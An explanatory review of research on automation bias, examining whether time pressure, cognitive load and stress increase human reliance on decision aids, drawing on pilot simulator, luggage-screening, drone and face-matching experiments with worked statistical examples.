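# Time pressure, cognitive load and reliance on technology in high-stakes decisions

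## What over-reliance means and how it is measured

Over-reliance on automation means following a machine's output when it is wrong and the person in charge could have known better. Researchers first studied it systematically in aviation, and later in medicine, process control and military command. The machines are decision aids, meaning that they supply an alert, a classification or a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. They range from a cockpit warning light to an AI language model that recommends a diagnosis.

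Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress can make over-reliance worse or reduce it, but they leave the matter outside the scope of their brief. A common claim is that people rely on these aids most when they are under pressure. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on nuclear regulation, lists time pressure, high workload and irreversibility as classic conditions for fast, intuitive judgment, which could suggest that people under pressure accept whatever is on the screen. However, the experiments Stein cites at this point concern risk-taking, not machine advice, and their results are mixed. In one set, time pressure had little effect on choices that involved only gains, though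 it did change choices that involved losses.

The claim also runs three questions together:

- Does pressure make people follow an aid more?
- Does pressure make people follow a *wrong* aid more?
- Do the decisions get worse?

Each of these questions has to be answered separately, because someone can follow an aid more often, make more mistakes by following it, and still make better decisions overall than she would have without it.

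### The terms

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the aid, whether or not the aid is right. Over-reliance requires that the aid was wrong and that the person had the means to find out, so unlike reliance, the term implies some blame. If a guard with one sensor and no window believes a false alarm, the guard is mistaken but hardly over-reliant, because there was no way to check it.

Automation bias describes how a person reaches a decision. Mosier and colleagues, who worked on the first cockpit studies, wrote the definition that most later work repeats. It says that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). That is, they use the aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Kahn and colleagues define the term more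 loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The choice of definition affects how many cases are counted. A person who never checks an excellent aid shows automation bias on every case by Mosier's definition, but almost never over-relies, because the aid is rarely wrong.

The errors come in two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation onto a road with a "closed" sign in plain view. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" where she meant "from" because the spelling checker underlined nothing. Stein observes that people who make omission errors treat the lack of a warning as information, when it may reflect only the limits of what the aid can detect.

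Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-reliance: a person rejects an aid's advice when following it would have given a better result. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches the aid's actual accuracy. Reliance can differ from trust. For example, a doctor with a low opinion of a program may still accept its answer when she has nothing else to base a decision on.

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and the choice affects the result. Some count how often the person's final answer agrees with the aid's. Others ask for an answer before the advice appears and another afterwards, and count the switches. A third approach is to record verification, the checking of the aid's output against independent evidence, for instance by logging which documents the person opened. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach counted edits. They gave 260 people online a hiring task in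 which each applicant came with a score, apparently from an algorithm, that the participants could change. People whose algorithm was biased changed the scores more than people whose algorithm was not, so on average they relied on it less. Yet about 60% of them did not report a bias when asked directly. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that most people were taken in, and the edits alone would have suggested healthy suspicion. (The two are related: those who relied less were also likelier to notice.)

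### Time pressure, cognitive load and acute stress

"Pressure" covers at least three conditions. One is time pressure, which means having less time than one would choose to take. It can be treated as the ratio of the time a task needs to the time available, so the same thirty-second limit can put a novice under heavy pressure and an expert under none. Experimenters create time pressure with a deadline, a countdown or a picture that disappears after a second or two.

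Cognitive load is the demand that a task, or several tasks at once, places on attention and working memory. The usual way to raise it is to add a second task, such as mental arithmetic while driving, or to put more objects on the screen. Cognitive load can be high without time pressure, and vice versa.

Acute stress is a short-term bodily and emotional response to threat. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015), a NASA research review that also analyzes airline accidents, uses a theory of appraisal to distinguish stress from the response to a situation that is only difficult. People gather their resources to meet a difficult situation, and their performance may even improve. As the review defines it, stress starts when the situation becomes physically or socially threatening and people doubt that they can manage it. Anxiety then takes up attention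 and working memory that the task needs.

Laboratories cannot put volunteers in mortal danger. Dismukes and colleagues judge the nearest substitutes to be social anxiety, such as that caused by public speaking, and the threat of an electric shock, though both are much milder than the real thing. Loud noise seems to be the most common method, but it is a doubtful one because noise can interfere with a task directly without frightening anyone. They would not count sleep loss as a stressor, because fatigue tends to lower arousal while stress tends to raise it. Many experimenters never checked whether their method had induced any stress, and the reviewers put most weight on the relatively few experiments that included a physiological measure such as heart rate.

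Stress and workload are harder to tell apart in a cockpit than in theory. As workload rises, a person may deliberately drop less important tasks as a strategy, become stressed about failing, or do both at once. The reviewers knew of no study that directly compared the effect of anxiety with that of a second task. They identified 212 crew errors in 12 airline accidents, but their method could not separate stress from workload, time pressure or unfamiliar procedures. This hardly mattered for their purpose, which was to make crews less prone to error. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know which kind of pressure changes reliance, and accident reports will seldom show that.

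### Why more reliance can be the better policy

Suppose an aid is right in 85 of 100 cases, and an analyst working alone is right in 90 when she has ample time and 70 when she is rushed. She ignores the aid when she has ample time and scores 90, but follows it every time when she is rushed and scores 85.

She has gone from never following wrong advice to following it 15 times, which would look like a dramatic failure in a study that counted only commission errors. But under the same pressure without the aid, she would have scored 70, so the aid raises her score by 15 points, to 85. Hurrying lowers her score by 5 points with the aid and would have lowered it by 20 without it.

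The 15-point gain can be broken down by assuming that her own mistakes fall evenly across the cases, whether or not the aid is right. When rushed, she would have got 30% of the aid's 85 correct cases wrong, so following it corrects 25.5 errors. She would also have got 70% of the aid's 15 wrong cases right, so following it there adds 10.5 errors. The difference is 15. Those 10.5 cases are real over-reliance, since she would have got them right alone even in a hurry, but they result from following the aid every time, which is also how she gains the 25.5.

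She could do better by choosing case by case only if she had some clue as to when the aid fails. Suppose the question is a yes-or-no one and she has only her own answer and the aid's. When she is hurried, the two disagree in 36 cases out of 100 and the aid is right in 25.5 of those, so siding with the aid is correct. With ample time, they disagree in 22 cases and she is right in 13.5, so siding with herself is correct. It is therefore sensible for her to switch to the aid's answer when time is short.

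This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which is false in war. If each error the aid causes does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as each error it prevents (25.5 divided by 10.5), always following it becomes the worse policy, even when she is in a hurry. An error caused by a false report of an incoming missile attack could easily be that much worse. The example shows that a count of wrong advice followed cannot, by itself, establish that relying on machines under pressure is harmful, but it does not show that such reliance is safe.

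### The comparison a study needs

Counting agreement with wrong advice can also suggest reliance where there is none. Suppose the analyst has the aid switched on but never looks at it. On a yes-or-no question, whenever she and the aid are both wrong, her answer matches the bad advice. This happens in 1.5 of the aid's 15 wrong cases when she has ample time, and in 4.5 when she is rushed. Her apparent "commission errors" triple even though she never follows the aid, because she makes more mistakes when rushed and some of them coincide with the aid's.

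A study needs to show an interaction, meaning that the effect of pressure depends on whether the aid is present or on whether it is right. In the simplest design, some people have ample time and others are hurried, and only some people in each group have the aid. The table applies this design to the analyst, again assuming that her own mistakes are spread evenly.

| Percentage of correct decisions | Ample time | Rushed | Change in points |
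|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, all cases | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| With the aid, all cases | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| With the aid, cases where it is right | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| With the aid, cases where it is wrong | 90 | 0 | −90 |

The top two rows show whether decisions get worse under pressure. Pressure lowers the analyst's accuracy by 20 points without the aid and by 5 with it, an interaction of 15 points in the aid's favour. The bottom two rows show whether pressure makes her rely on the aid more. Her accuracy rises where the aid is right and falls sharply where it is wrong, as expected if she is following the aid more. If pressure had only made her sloppier, her accuracy would have dropped by about 20 points on both kinds of case.

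Many studies lack one of these cells. If every participant has the aid, the experiment cannot show whether pressure would have done as much damage without it. If they are all busy, it can show that busy people over-rely, but not that being busy is the reason. Interactions are also hard to detect. With four equal groups, the estimate of an interaction (the difference between two differences) has twice the standard error of the estimate of the main effect of pressure, so a study needs about four times as many participants to detect an interaction of the same size. "No significant interaction" in a small experiment is therefore often only weak evidence that there is no interaction.

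### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy also hides the kind of mistake people make. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for tasks in which someone must say whether a target is there, splits performance into sensitivity, how well a person tells signal from noise, and criterion, how ready she is to say "signal". Both come from the hit rate *H* (the share of real signals she reports) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of empty cases she reports as signals):

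*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A *c* of zero means no bias toward either answer, and a negative *c* means a bias toward saying "signal".

Suppose an operator checks 100 radar traces that contain an aircraft and 100 that don't. Without time pressure, she reports 84 of the aircraft and raises 16 false alarms, so *d′* is about 2 and *c* is 0. Under time pressure, her false alarms rise to 31. If her hits also rise to 93, *d′* is still about 2 but *c* falls to about −0.5, so she distinguishes traces with an aircraft from those without as well as before but is more willing to report one. If her hits instead fall to 69, *c* is still 0 but *d′* halves to about 1, so she has become worse at telling the traces apart. The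 two cases need different remedies, even though the number of false alarms is the same.

An aid ought to move the criterion. After an alert a reasonable operator needs less evidence of her own before she says "signal", and after silence she needs more. How far she should move depends on how good her own eyes are. Suppose aircraft appear in half the traces, the aid is right 85% of the time either way, its mistakes are unrelated to hers, and all errors cost the same. After an alert the odds of a real aircraft are then 85 to 15, and the best criterion is

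*c* = ln(15/85) / *d′* = −1.73 / *d′*

With ample time and a *d′* of 2, the operator's best criterion is about −0.87, and she should go along with roughly 45% of the aid's false alerts. If time pressure cuts her *d′* to 1, the best criterion is −1.73, and she should go along with about 89% of them. Her commission errors nearly double even though she is using the best criterion in both cases. A shift of criterion towards the aid is therefore evidence of more reliance, but it is evidence of over-reliance only if the criterion moves further than the best one does.

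### Why pressure might change reliance

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and they do not all point the same way.

The most familiar explanation is that people over-rely to save effort, since accepting an answer takes less work than looking for evidence. If so, anything that makes it harder for people to think for themselves, such as a deadline or a second task, should make them rely more on both right and wrong advice and check it less. More serious consequences for mistakes should have the opposite effect, and Stein reports experimental work in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds. But the prediction holds only if using the aid takes less effort than working without it. When advice takes three screens to reach or a paragraph to read, a busy person saves effort by ignoring it. People can also over-rely to save effort when there is no emergency.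 Stein's main worry is the reviewer with months to spare who has learned that an aid is usually right and has stopped checking it.

Narrowed attention is a separate idea that concerns arousal more than time pressure. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses, starting with peripheral ones. This can help or harm performance, depending on whether the task requires the lost cues. The theory would predict that a frightened operator follows a decision aid more if it is in the middle of her display, missing the instruments that would have contradicted it, but overlooks the aid if it is at the edge.

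The evidence that stress narrows attention is decent but mixed. Dismukes and colleagues describe an experiment by Hockey in which people tracked a target in the centre of their view while watching for lights at the sides. Loud noise improved the tracking but worsened detection of the lights. Weltman and colleagues found a similar loss among novice divers in a pressure chamber, whose raised heart rates indicated anxiety. The divers missed more of the lights but did no worse at the central task. Other experiments contradict the idea that stress keeps people on the main task. Keinan and colleagues found that social stress increased interference from irrelevant information, and Morelli and Burton found that people who had just seen disturbing photographs were worse at following moving objects among distractors. The reviewers conclude that stress alters attention, but not in a single pattern.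 None of these tasks involved a decision aid, so applying the findings to reliance is an inference.

Divided attention can lead to over-reliance even when people are not afraid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation bias and complacency (poor monitoring of an automated system), which researchers had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and they argued that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. If so, adding a second task should make people miss the aid's failures, while a tight deadline on a single task would not necessarily do so. Experience should offer little protection, since the review found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome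 complacency. Removing the competing task should help more than telling people to be careful.

The simplest mechanism is that checking takes time. An operator with twenty seconds can do a five-second check almost as well as one with twenty minutes, but she cannot complete a one-minute check, however calm and diligent she is. On this account, whether she can verify the aid's output depends on how long the check takes relative to the time left, which is one reason why studies of doctors and prescribing software pay attention to how hard the advice is to verify. If she cannot check the output, she must still accept or reject it, and her existing trust in the aid will probably decide which. Extra time will not help her if there is no independent evidence to check the output against.

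## Pilots in flight simulators

The idea of automation bias came from airliner cockpits, where machines gradually took over the pilot's work. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, traces the change from airmail pilots who followed railway lines by eye to crews who spend most of a flight reading screens. Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of experiments, writes that the industry and safety agencies promoted automation because human error contributed to so many crashes. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) saw that automation had created a new difficulty by turning the pilot into a manager who watches displays for faults that almost never appear. People are poor at that kind of watching, especially when tired.

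As an example of what can go wrong, Mosier cites the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They set "−33", but in the mode they were using, this meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into mountains several miles short of the airport. The two set-ups look much alike on the panel. To catch the mistake, the crew had to compare the setting with the mode, and Mosier argues that displays that make everything look simple discourage this.

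The crash is not a clear case of automation bias, because nobody in the cockpit took bad advice from a machine. Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues asked the narrower question of whether people who have an aid that announces problems stop looking at the instruments that could prove it wrong.

### Students with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds and the event counted as missed.

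Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same six. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students "65% accuracy" on the unannounced events, but her own averages imply 59%. The 65% looks like the commission rate in the wrong place.)

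A shortage of time seems unlikely to explain most of these errors, because the gauge that contradicted the aid was on the same screen and took little more than a glance to check. Blind trust is not a good explanation either, because the students followed the aid even though they thought it was right only about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time on each count. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

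The scores in Skitka's report show that the students with an aid did better over the whole session than those without one. According to the journal article's abstract, the students without an aid did better, but that is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, not of the whole session.

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
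| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

Skitka does not report the unaided students' result for the six events in the third row, but subtracting the other rows from the total leaves about 6. That is plausible, since they had no wrong instruction to follow. The second row slightly overstates how well both groups did, because she counted any response to an unannounced event, right or wrong, as noticing it.

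On these figures, the aid prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about 6. It was worth having unless the errors it caused were on average more than about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. The experiment is good evidence that an aid creates new kinds of error, but not that people are better off without one.

The 65% also cannot be attributed to haste or workload, because every student had the same tasks and the same ten seconds, with no easier or slower session for comparison.

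### The false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots used to computerized cockpits rather than students, who have little training and nothing at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the research, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. As the pilots prepared, the experimenters reminded them that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the alerting system's message. The system then announced a fire that did not exist.

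Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' memories partly explain this apparent contradiction. Mosier reports that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several other indicators that they "remembered" confirming the fire, although none had been present. A pilot who believed she had seen them would have thought she was following her own rule. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots see what they expect to see. But the pilots described the indicators only after the event, so they may have misread the panel at the time or formed the false memory later, when they had a decision to explain. In either case, a crew's recollection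 that it checked a warning is weak evidence that it did.

The pilots said they considered shutting down the engine the riskier choice when only the message pointed to a fire. This weakens the argument that they were sensibly ready to act on an alarm because shutting down a healthy engine could be a smaller mistake than ignoring a burning one. Aviation Today also mentions an experiment by another team in which 75% of crews with an automatic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with a paper checklist. If the flights were otherwise alike, the type of checklist caused the difference.

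Mosier and her colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, not how much time or how many tasks they had, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the pressure of an engine fire contributed to the pilots' mistake. The pilots might have looked at the other indicators if they had felt less hurried. The students' behaviour gives some reason to doubt this, since they followed wrong instructions at a high rate with no emergency.

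### Adding tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied how much people had to do. They ran two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation, in four 30-minute sessions. In the busy version, people steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

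After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

Both groups were equally busy, but the group with the constant routine missed far more than the group with the changeable one. People with other work to do seem to have stopped watching a routine that behaved the same way all the time. The constant group included people whose routine was poor, so the routine did not have to be excellent for this to happen.

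This is the best evidence in the cockpit research that cognitive load increases over-reliance. However, people detected nearly everything when monitoring was their only task, which left little room for the type of routine to make a difference. A harder monitoring task might have revealed some complacency there too. The finding also covers only omission errors, in which people failed to notice what the routine had missed, and not cases where people obey a wrong instruction. The experimenters changed the number of tasks, not the time available for each.

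Skitka's students provide weak evidence against the load account for commission errors, since those who found the session easy followed more of the wrong instructions. The causation could easily run the other way, though, because pressing whichever button the aid named would make the session easier. Skitka also found no sign that the aid freed up the students' attention. Students with the aid steered no better than those without it and rated the work as equally difficult.

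### Taking away time

Only one of these experiments compared hurried decisions with unhurried ones. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios. In each, the pilots called up whatever information they wanted, then made a diagnosis and decided what to do. The experimenters varied the time pressure, whether the pieces of information agreed, and whether the first piece came from an automated system or another source.

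Time pressure had a strong effect. Hurried pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, especially when the indicators conflicted. According to Mosier's later account, pilots generally responded to a conflict by taking longer, looking at more information and double-checking it. A deadline takes away the time for these checks when pilots most need to make them.

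The result for automation was less expected. Whether the first information came from an automated system made no difference to any of the measures, according to the abstract of *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*. If pilots defer to machines in particular, an automated first report should have led them to search less or make more mistakes than a report from elsewhere. So the study gives clear evidence on one of the three questions about pressure, that decisions get worse, but it does not support the idea that pilots cope with a deadline by deferring to the machine. They may have given too much weight to whatever they learned first, regardless of its source.

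This does not show that pressure leaves reliance on machines unchanged. An average across all the scenarios could hide an effect that appears only when pilots are hurried, and the abstract does not mention a test for one. A first report from an automated system is also weaker than a recommendation. The false fire message in the earlier study was in effect a prompt to act, and the 2007 results do not show how often hurried pilots would obey such a prompt compared with unhurried ones.

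The pilots' confidence bore no relation to their accuracy, and it was higher when they had looked at less information. The second finding may be partly because problems that look simple need less research. Still, a hurried pilot who has missed the decisive reading may not feel the doubt that would make her go back and look for it.

Acute stress is harder to study in a simulator. PsyPost's *Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies* describes a simulator study of pilots at a single airline, whose self-reported stress did not predict how well they made decisions. The researchers suggest that the simulator may have been less stressful than a real emergency. That explanation is reasonable, and it applies equally to the false engine fire, because pilots who know they are in a simulator also know that a fire cannot hurt them.

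### Accountability, second pilots and training

Stein points out that people who feel accountable make fewer errors, but this doesn't show whether others can impose that feeling. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

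The researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and it may exist only because careful people tend both to feel responsible and to check things. Professional pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. In either case, ordering pilots to be accountable would probably not change much.

A second person in the cockpit is the traditional safeguard. Two people should notice more than one, but people also tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 144 students fly the desktop simulation either alone or in pairs. Across the whole experiment, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Crew size had no significant effect on either number.

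However, the experimenters also gave the co-pilots 75 two-digit multiplication problems to do while they helped watch the gauges, to imitate a real co-pilot's duties. Given what Parasuraman and colleagues found about competing tasks, a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. The experiment did not include such co-pilots, so it cannot separate social loafing from distraction. With 48 crews of each size, it would probably have detected a difference of about one error in six but could have missed a smaller benefit. Skitka mentions a companion study in which pairs of professional pilots still showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

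The same experiment tested three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group of students that they *could* check the aid against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect.

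Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They may have improved partly because they followed the aid less in general, including when it was right. Skitka's outcome measures were the two kinds of error, so they would not show this.

The training had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because an event that the aid fails to announce, unlike a wrong instruction, gives the student no occasion to check. To catch it, she has to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight, but steering with one hand and watching a map leave her little attention for that, however well she understands the problem.

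## Screening bags, matching faces and supervising drones against the clock

Experiments on visual detection vary the time allowed more often than the cockpit experiments did, because a deadline is easy to set when the task is to decide whether something is in a picture. Experimenters shorten the deadline, add an aid of known accuracy and count the errors. Many participants are students or online volunteers, so the results are better evidence of how a short deadline affects judgment than of how airport staff or drone crews behave.

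### Drone operators with less time

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied how much time people had and whether the aid was highly reliable. People with less time depended on the aid more. This improved overall performance when the aid was good, but when the aid was poor, time pressure made performance worse.

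Scores rose with the good aid, which suggests that hurried people accepted correct advice they would otherwise have overruled. If they had only become more careless, scores would have fallen with both aids.

Rice and Keller reported something similar in another 2009 paper. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better.

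Rice and colleagues suggest that their result points to a way to stop people from ignoring good aids. This would be risky, because their results with the poor aid show that people in a hurry also follow bad advice more readily.

The benefit of time pressure also depends on how hard the task is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* varied both the search difficulty and the time available, and found that pressure helped only when the target was hard to find. This makes sense, because a hurried person can still see an obvious target and has little to gain from deferring to the automation.

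### A luggage aid no better than the screener

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that time pressure increased reliance on technology. They showed 45 novices X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other five. After a brief glimpse of the whole bag, the novices could see it only through a small window that they moved with the mouse. This let the experimenters record how much of the bag they uncovered.

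Each participant did half the task alone and half with an aid that showed green for "no threat" or red for "threat" before each bag appeared. The aid was right 85% of the time and made eight false alarms for every weapon it missed.

The shorter time limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more weapons. It also reduced sensitivity (how well they told dangerous bags from safe ones) from 2.81 to 1.96. The aid did not reliably increase or decrease the effect of time pressure on any measure, including response time and the share of the bag that people uncovered.

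Rieger and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that earlier experiments, including those of Rice and his collaborators, set much shorter time limits, which may have left people no choice but to depend on the aid. The second is that in the luggage task the aid was not worth depending on, since people were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

The averages support both explanations. With ten seconds, people took about three seconds to find a weapon and six and a half to clear a safe bag, so a five-second limit hurried them without making the task impossible. Someone who copied the aid every time would have scored 85%, about five points below people with ten seconds and only one point above people with five, so hurried people had little reason to change how they used it.

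They had some reason to treat the aid's two verdicts differently. In each block of 60 bags, the aid showed green 23 times and was wrong once, and showed red 37 times and was wrong eight times. Green was therefore right 96% of the time and red 78%. A hurried screener would have done well to trust green more and keep doubting red. People searched less of the safe bags when they had the aid, but time pressure did not strengthen this tendency.

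Hurried people did use a shortcut unrelated to the aid. They seem to have coped with the deadline by relying on their experience of where weapons turned up. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people were equally good at finding weapons there and elsewhere. With five seconds, they were 4.8 points better in that quarter.

The null result has two weaknesses. With groups of only 21 and 24 people, a modest interaction could easily go undetected. The experimenters also excluded three people from the five-second group who, in the second half, either never answered or answered without uncovering any of the bag. That is reasonable in a study of visual search, but people who answer without looking may be copying the aid, so the exclusions could have removed those who relied on it most.

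### Advice before or after the look

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) reported two earlier luggage experiments that tested whether the timing of advice matters. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and they worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with an aid of low reliability. The aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag in the first experiment, and after the inspection but before the final decision in the second.

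Time pressure hurt performance both with and without an aid when the advice came first, but only without one when the advice came afterwards. In that case, people with an aid did about as well in 4.5 seconds as in 9, even if the aid was the less reliable one.

One likely reason is that early advice changes how people search, while late advice changes only what they decide. In the 2021 study, people with the aid stopped searching safe bags sooner, so they gathered less evidence of their own and relied on the aid's answer instead. People who get the advice afterwards have already finished their own search, however rushed, and have some idea of how sure they are. They can follow the advice when they saw little and keep their own answer when they saw a gun. Under time pressure they will be unsure more often, so they will take the aid's answer more often, which can make up for the poorer search.

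Advice given after the inspection may also work better for a simpler reason, which is that people don't have to split the same few seconds between the advice and the image. The less reliable aid also helped in the second experiment, so pausing to reconsider may help regardless of the quality of the advice. Because the comparison is between two experiments, something other than the order could have differed.

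Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. This conflicts with Rice and colleagues' finding that hurried people with a good aid did better. Late advice prevented a loss, but the person and aid together still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

In a later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for letters in simulated medical images, alone or with a highly reliable aid. They varied the time limit from image to image in one experiment and between blocks in another. In both, the shorter limit lowered the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with the aid. People and the aid together were still less sensitive than the aid alone at every level of time pressure.

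People in these experiments searched less when they were hurried and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people were following the aid without checking thoroughly. The drop in searching with the aid supports that conclusion better than the drop under a deadline, because a deadline shortens searches even without an aid.

### Matching faces

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on how people change their minds. In an online experiment, 129 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. People gave a first answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

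Hua and colleagues published the final scores and the average of the first and final scores, from which the first-answer scores below follow.

| Viewing time | First answer correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) | Gain (points) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6 | 79.8 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5 | 79.3 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| 2 seconds | 62.8 | 77.6 | 14.8 | 17.7 |

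Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered people's scores by 4.8 points before they saw the system's answer and by 2.2 points afterwards. The interaction between viewing time and seeing the answer is statistically reliable but small, accounting for about 3% of the variation left after the other effects are set aside (partial eta squared = 0.03). The gain from the system was about a quarter of a standard deviation larger at two seconds than at ten (*d* = 0.24).

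This result also came from a second attempt. A first experiment, with an easier set of faces, pointed the same way but was not statistically reliable, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues think people did so well unaided that the system could add little. Their explanation fits the finding that time pressure is useful only when targets are hard to find, though one clear result in two attempts is modest evidence.

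People changed their answers more often after a two-second look, so in the ordinary sense they relied more on the system. But as Hua and colleagues point out, people's first answers are worse after a shorter look and so conflict with the system's more often. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people switched to the system's answer in 45–50% of these conflicts at every viewing time. Much of the extra reliance may therefore come from more frequent conflicts, with little change in how readily people deferred.

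Confidence seems to have been a large part of that rule. When the system was right, people switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had been guessing and on 7% of those where they had been definite. When it was wrong, they switched on 33% and 7%. People were more likely to take the system's answer when they were unsure of their own, but being unsure did not help them judge whether the system was right.

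Time pressure did not reliably make people accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs of faces the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell between their first and final answers by 44% of its starting level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The smaller drop at ten seconds may reflect an effect of time pressure, but the result comes from only six pairs, two at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

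Over the whole experiment, people switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times. Switching therefore helped overall, unless each switch to a wrong answer did about 11 times as much harm as each switch to a right answer did good. At a border crossing, the kind of error the system makes would matter as well as the number, because one kind delays a traveller and the other may admit an impostor.

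Participants saw the photographs for two or ten seconds, but in both cases the photographs had gone by the time the advice arrived, so nobody could check the advice against them. Participants also had no deadline for answering. The experiment therefore shows what people do when a short look has left them with weak evidence, but not whether people who can still see the evidence skip a check because they are running out of time.

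### Why the person and the aid together do worse than the aid

Hua's participants scored about 79%, but they would have scored 92.3% if they had accepted every answer from the system. Their first answers were right only 74% of the time even when they called them "definite", so they could not beat the system's score by overruling it whenever they felt sure, though some may have expected to. Without a better clue to when the system was wrong, their most accurate policy was to accept all its answers.

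People usually have no such figure for themselves. They know the aid makes mistakes, so when they disagree with it, the case may look like one of those mistakes. Each time they overrule correct advice, they get a case wrong that the aid had right. They could make up for some of these mistakes by catching the aid's errors, but a good aid makes few errors, and people miss many of them.

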